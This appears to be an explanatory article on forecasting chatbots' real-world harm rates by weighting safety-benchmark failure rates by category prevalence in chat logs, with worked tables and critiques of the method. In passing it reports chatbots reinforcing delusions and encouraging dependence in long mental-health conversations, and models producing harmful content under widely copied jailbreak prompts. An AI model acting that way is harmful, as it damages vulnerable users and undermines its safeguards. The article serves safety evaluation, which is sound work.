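Single-message tests can also miss problems that develop over a longer conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used the auditing tool Petri to simulate users with conditions such as depression, mania and psychosis in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. A judge model scored each reply for concerning behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion or encouraging dependence. The scores rose as conversations went on, fastest for simulated mania and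 psychosis. Some of that rise may come from the simulated users, which were instructed to provoke a failure within ten turns and could push harder each time.

The results suggest that a model can pass a test of opening messages and still do harm later in a long conversation. They don't show how often this happens in actual use, because real users with these conditions don't usually try to make a chatbot fail.

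## Turning a benchmark score into a forecast for real traffic

A reader who has only published benchmark scores can still make a rough forecast of a harm rate. Take the model's failure rate in each category of harm, multiply it by the category's prevalence in a public collection of chats, and add up the results:

forecast = Σ *p* × *g*

As before, *p* is the prevalence of a category and *g* is the failure rate on the benchmark's prompts. The forecast needs an error range. If the harm rate of a past model is known, running the same calculation on that model and comparing the result with the known rate shows how wide the range should be.

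### Claude 3 Haiku

Yu and colleagues apply this method to 20 models. Their failure rates come from an older benchmark. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AIR-BENCH 2024*, took 314 kinds of risk from government regulations and company policies and built 5,694 prompts to cover them. The prevalences are the shares that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged in WildChat. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the calculation is:

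| Category | Refused | Failed | Prevalence | Forecast per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 19.4% | 5.93% | 1,150 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 15.2% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Total | | | | 1,278 |

The failure rates for sexual content and violence are similar, but the forecast for sexual content is nearly ten times higher because users request it much more often.

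The full table in the paper's appendix is better for checking its calculations, because a shorter table in the main text swaps the refusal rates for sexual content and violence. The latest version still has this error. The products printed in the shorter table are correct, but multiplying the numbers beside them gives about 900 and 150 per 100,000 instead.

### How weighting can reverse two models

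Suppose model A fails on 2% of sexual requests and 30% of violent ones, and model B fails on 10% of each. If the two categories are weighted equally, A looks worse, with an average failure rate of 16% against B's 10%. Weighting them by their prevalence in WildChat gives a forecast of about 356 harmful answers per 100,000 for A and 672 for B. A has the lower forecast whenever sexual requests are more than 2.5 times as common as violent ones. In WildChat they are 7.5 times as common, so the ranking would hold even if its prevalences were somewhat inaccurate.

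Weighting failure rates by prevalence can change how models rank on the total forecast. Yu and colleagues write that weighting preserves the ranking, but this is true only within a single category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number. In their data, Claude 3 Opus has a lower average failure rate across the four categories than Llama 3 8B (14.9% against 17.1%) but a higher weighted forecast (about 2,000 per 100,000 against 1,368). The reversal comes entirely from sexual content, where Opus failed 31.2% of the time and Llama 19.8%.

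### Testing the forecast against known rates

In WildChat, OpenAI's filter flagged 5.18% of the chatbot's answers. Two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo produced about 70% of the conversations, and their weighted forecasts are 3.8% and 3.3%, too low by a factor of about 1.5. This test is easy to pass because the prevalences come from the same conversations and the same filter. The four prevalences also add up to only 6.9%, so any failure rate above about 38% would have given a forecast within a factor of two.

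A harder test combines WildChat's prevalences with GPT-5.4's scores on Challenging Prompts and compares the results with the harm rates that Williams and colleagues measured in ChatGPT. Five categories have similar names in both sources.

| Category | Unsafe share on the benchmark | Prevalence in WildChat | Forecast | Actual rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 5.93% | 397 | 110.2 | 3.6 times too high |
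| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.70% | 147 | 63.4 | 2.3 times too high |
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.79% | 134 | 13.7 | 9.7 times too high |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.14% | 8 | 39.0 | 4.9 times too low |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 0.05% | 0.7 | 3.7 | 5.7 times too low |

Forecasts and actual rates are per 100,000 answers. The forecasts are poor estimates of the actual rates, though their total is only three times too high because most of it comes from sexual content and harassment. They are better at ranking the categories than at estimating their rates. Their rank correlation with the actual rates is 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the benchmark scores alone and 0.7 for the prevalences alone. With five categories, that improvement could easily be due to chance.

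A range of a factor of ten either way would have covered all five errors, and it is about the narrowest these results support for a single category. For Claude 3 Haiku's sexual content, the range is 115 to 11,500 per 100,000. Replaying WildChat through OpenAI's models had an error range of about the same size, even though replay doesn't depend on benchmark prompts.

Yu and colleagues suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on deployment risk and adding a safety margin, as engineers do. That may be sensible for a cautious decision about whether to release a model, but it is a poor rule for forecasting, because three of the five forecasts here were already too high.

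### What the method assumes

The calculation assumes that benchmark prompts are as hard to refuse as real requests in the same category. AIR-BENCH 2024's prompts could be easier or harder. Language models wrote most of them to have a clearly risky purpose, which makes them easy to refuse, and then reworded some in uncommon dialects or with an appeal to authority, which makes them harder. Rewording alone can change a forecast a great deal. Kimi K2's score fell from 0.81 to 0.62 on the modernised prompts of *AIR-BENCH Live*, which doubled its distance from a perfect score. Any forecast based on that distance would also double, even though the model and its users had not changed.

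Some real requests are also jailbreaks that people copy from the internet. Zhao and colleagues found one such prompt for erotic stories 3,903 times in WildChat. Only 211 users sent it, and automatic filters flagged 62% of the answers. A few persistent people can account for a lot of the harm in a category, and a benchmark that weights every prompt equally doesn't reflect this.

A second assumption is that refusing is the same as being safe. AIR-BENCH 2024 gives 1 point for a refusal, 0.5 for an evasive or ambiguous answer, and 0 for an answer that helps with the request. The refusal rate counts only answers that scored 1, so subtracting it from 100% treats every answer that scored 0.5 as harmful.

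This matters most for requests that many people would want answered. Zeng and colleagues report that Claude 3 models refused fewer than 20% of requests for advice in regulated fields such as medicine and law. If 3% of real messages asked for such advice, weighting by traffic would add at least 2,400 answers counted as harmful per 100,000 messages. That is nearly twice Haiku's total in the table, though many of those answers would be useful.

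Filters can instead make a forecast too low. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores on *AIR-BENCH Live* because prompts were blocked, and a forecast based on those scores would be zero harm in every category.

The categories must also mean the same thing in both datasets. On *AIR-BENCH Live*, GPT-4o scored 0.80 for "adult content", 0.38 for "erotic", 1.00 for non-consensual nudity and 0.00 for monetised sexual content. WildChat's label doesn't separate "adult content" from "erotic" requests. Multiplying the shortfall from a perfect score by WildChat's 5.93% gives a forecast of about 1,190 per 100,000 if real sexual requests resemble the "adult content" prompts, but about 3,680 if they resemble the "erotic" ones.

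For their "hate/toxicity" category, Yu and colleagues use only WildChat's figure for hate, 0.14%, and leave out harassment, which is five times as common. Including it would raise Haiku's forecast for the category from 7 to as much as 41. WildChat's five category shares add up to 7.6%, but the filter flagged only 6.05% of user messages, so adding up the categories probably counts some messages twice.

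In the GPT-5.4 test, "violence" means gory depictions in OpenAI's benchmark but probably something broader in its moderation filter. This mismatch may explain part of the largest error. The error for hate is harder to explain, because the benchmark's prompts were chosen for difficulty, which should have raised the forecast, yet it was too low. Either hateful requests were more common in ChatGPT than in WildChat, or many of the harmful answers followed messages that the filter would not have flagged.

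The last assumption is that the prevalence is accurate and current. WildChat's figures come from 2023 and early 2024, and they depend on the filter used. Zhao and colleagues ran a second classifier, Detoxify, alongside OpenAI's filter. At least one of the two flagged 10.46% of user messages, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. When they checked messages that only one classifier had flagged, most were toxic, so OpenAI's filter alone probably understates how common toxic messages are.

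The paper reports that sexual content made up 88.51% of flagged user messages, which works out to 5.4% of all user messages, but its breakdown by category gives 5.93%. The breakdown may count something other than user messages, so the unit is uncertain. The difference is small compared with the other errors, but a forecast given to three digits would look more precise than it is.

A reader can reduce some of these problems by running one filter on a newer collection of chats and mapping the filter's labels to the benchmark's categories by hand. Raman and colleagues propose a more general aid called a "BenchmarkCard". The benchmark's designers use it to record who wrote the prompts, whether conversations have one turn or several, and what outcome they measured. Someone planning to use the model then marks which of these conditions hold in their setting. A sample of real conversations is enough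 to check whether the prompts are realistic, but checking whether a harmful answer leads to actual harm requires following what users do afterwards.

### Severity weights

To allow for severity, multiply each category's forecast by a weight for how bad a typical failure is:

weighted harm = Σ *s* × *p* × *g*

In the example of models A and B, model A had the lower forecast because it rarely failed on sexual requests. If a violent failure counts as more than three times as bad as a sexual one, A becomes the worse model again. Relative severity is a value judgement, unlike prevalence, which can be measured, so a forecaster should report the ratio at which the order changes instead of presenting one set of weights as correct.

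Benchmarks seldom help with choosing severity weights. The review by Yu and colleagues includes 36 benchmarks that distinguish levels of severity, but only 14 of them come with a principled reason for their levels. A fixed weight for each harmful answer may also be too simple. Yu and colleagues point out that doubling the number of extremist answers might do more than twice the damage, because some harms spread through society.

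A forecast can be expressed in money, as when Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright failures would cost a platform with 1,000 daily users. They start with 3.6 million messages a year, take the 1% that are jailbreak attempts, and apply GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on copyright requests placed inside jailbreak prompts. They then multiply by a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit and by a typical award of $31,591. The result is about $14,000 a year, which they report as "on the order of" $10,000.

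This calculation is meant as an illustration, and several of its inputs are very rough. Nobody knows what share of jailbreak attempts concern copyright, so the calculation assumes they all do. The estimated chance of a lawsuit comes from comparing US copyright cases with takedown notices, which mostly have nothing to do with chatbots.

The award figure is also an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to the few very large awards and so understates the expected cost. If awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread the paper reports, the ordinary average is about 13 times higher, and the annual cost rises to roughly $170,000.

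The total harm a model does also depends on how many people use it. In a test of how models respond to American teenagers in mental-health crises, Yu and colleagues found that 12.5% of answers from each of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 fell below a "good" standard in conversations about suicide attempts. They estimated that the total potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, mostly because they assumed that 59% of these teenagers use ChatGPT and 3% use Claude.

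GPT-5.6 Sol's total potential harm is higher than Claude's, but its potential harm per conversation, based on the estimated number of conversations, is about a third lower. A public-health agency deciding where to act first would want the total, while a parent or school choosing a chatbot would want the figure per conversation.

### Other forecasts and the data they need

Prevalence weighting requires less data than the other methods, and its large errors are the price.

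| Method | Data needed | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence weighting | Failure rates by category and a public collection of chats | Anyone |
| Fitting a line to past releases | Scores and measured harm rates for several earlier models, with the same prompts and judge | The developer, or anyone if it publishes both |
| Replaying public chats | WildChat or a similar collection, access to the model and a judge model | Anyone who can query the model |
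| Replaying production chats | Recent logs, the new model, a judge model and a close copy of the product's software | The developer |

Even one measured harm rate changes the calculation. Suppose the forecast for the previous model was three times too high in some category. The natural correction is to divide the new model's forecast by three. The prevalence then cancels out, leaving

forecast = old harm rate × (new failure rate / old failure rate)

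This is the line fitted to past releases with its slope fixed at 1. Starting from GPT-5.2, it gives forecasts for GPT-5.4 of 48 per 100,000 for hate (the actual rate was 39.0), 152 for sexual content (110.2) and 62 for harassment (63.4). All three are much closer to the actual rates than the forecasts based on WildChat's prevalences.

The correction is less successful elsewhere. It forecasts 34 for violent wrongdoing and 27 for sexual content involving minors, each about 2.2 times too high. In three of these five categories, repeating GPT-5.2's harm rate would have been more accurate. The correction forecasts zero for non-violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.4 had no failures on the benchmark, and produces no forecast for extremism because both scores were zero.

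An outsider who can query the model should usually replay public chats through it instead of weighting benchmark scores. The prompts are real requests, and a judge model can grade each answer, so the outsider doesn't have to match categories between datasets or use refusal as a proxy for safety. The mix of requests is still out of date, and forecasts for work with tools are poor, but Sheahan and Carroll report an average error of only about a factor of three.

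Prevalence weighting is still useful when nobody outside the developer can query the model, for example because the developer has published the system card but not yet released the model, or has since withdrawn it. It can also show which category of harm most affects a comparison between two models, and how much the prevalence would have to change to reverse their ranking.
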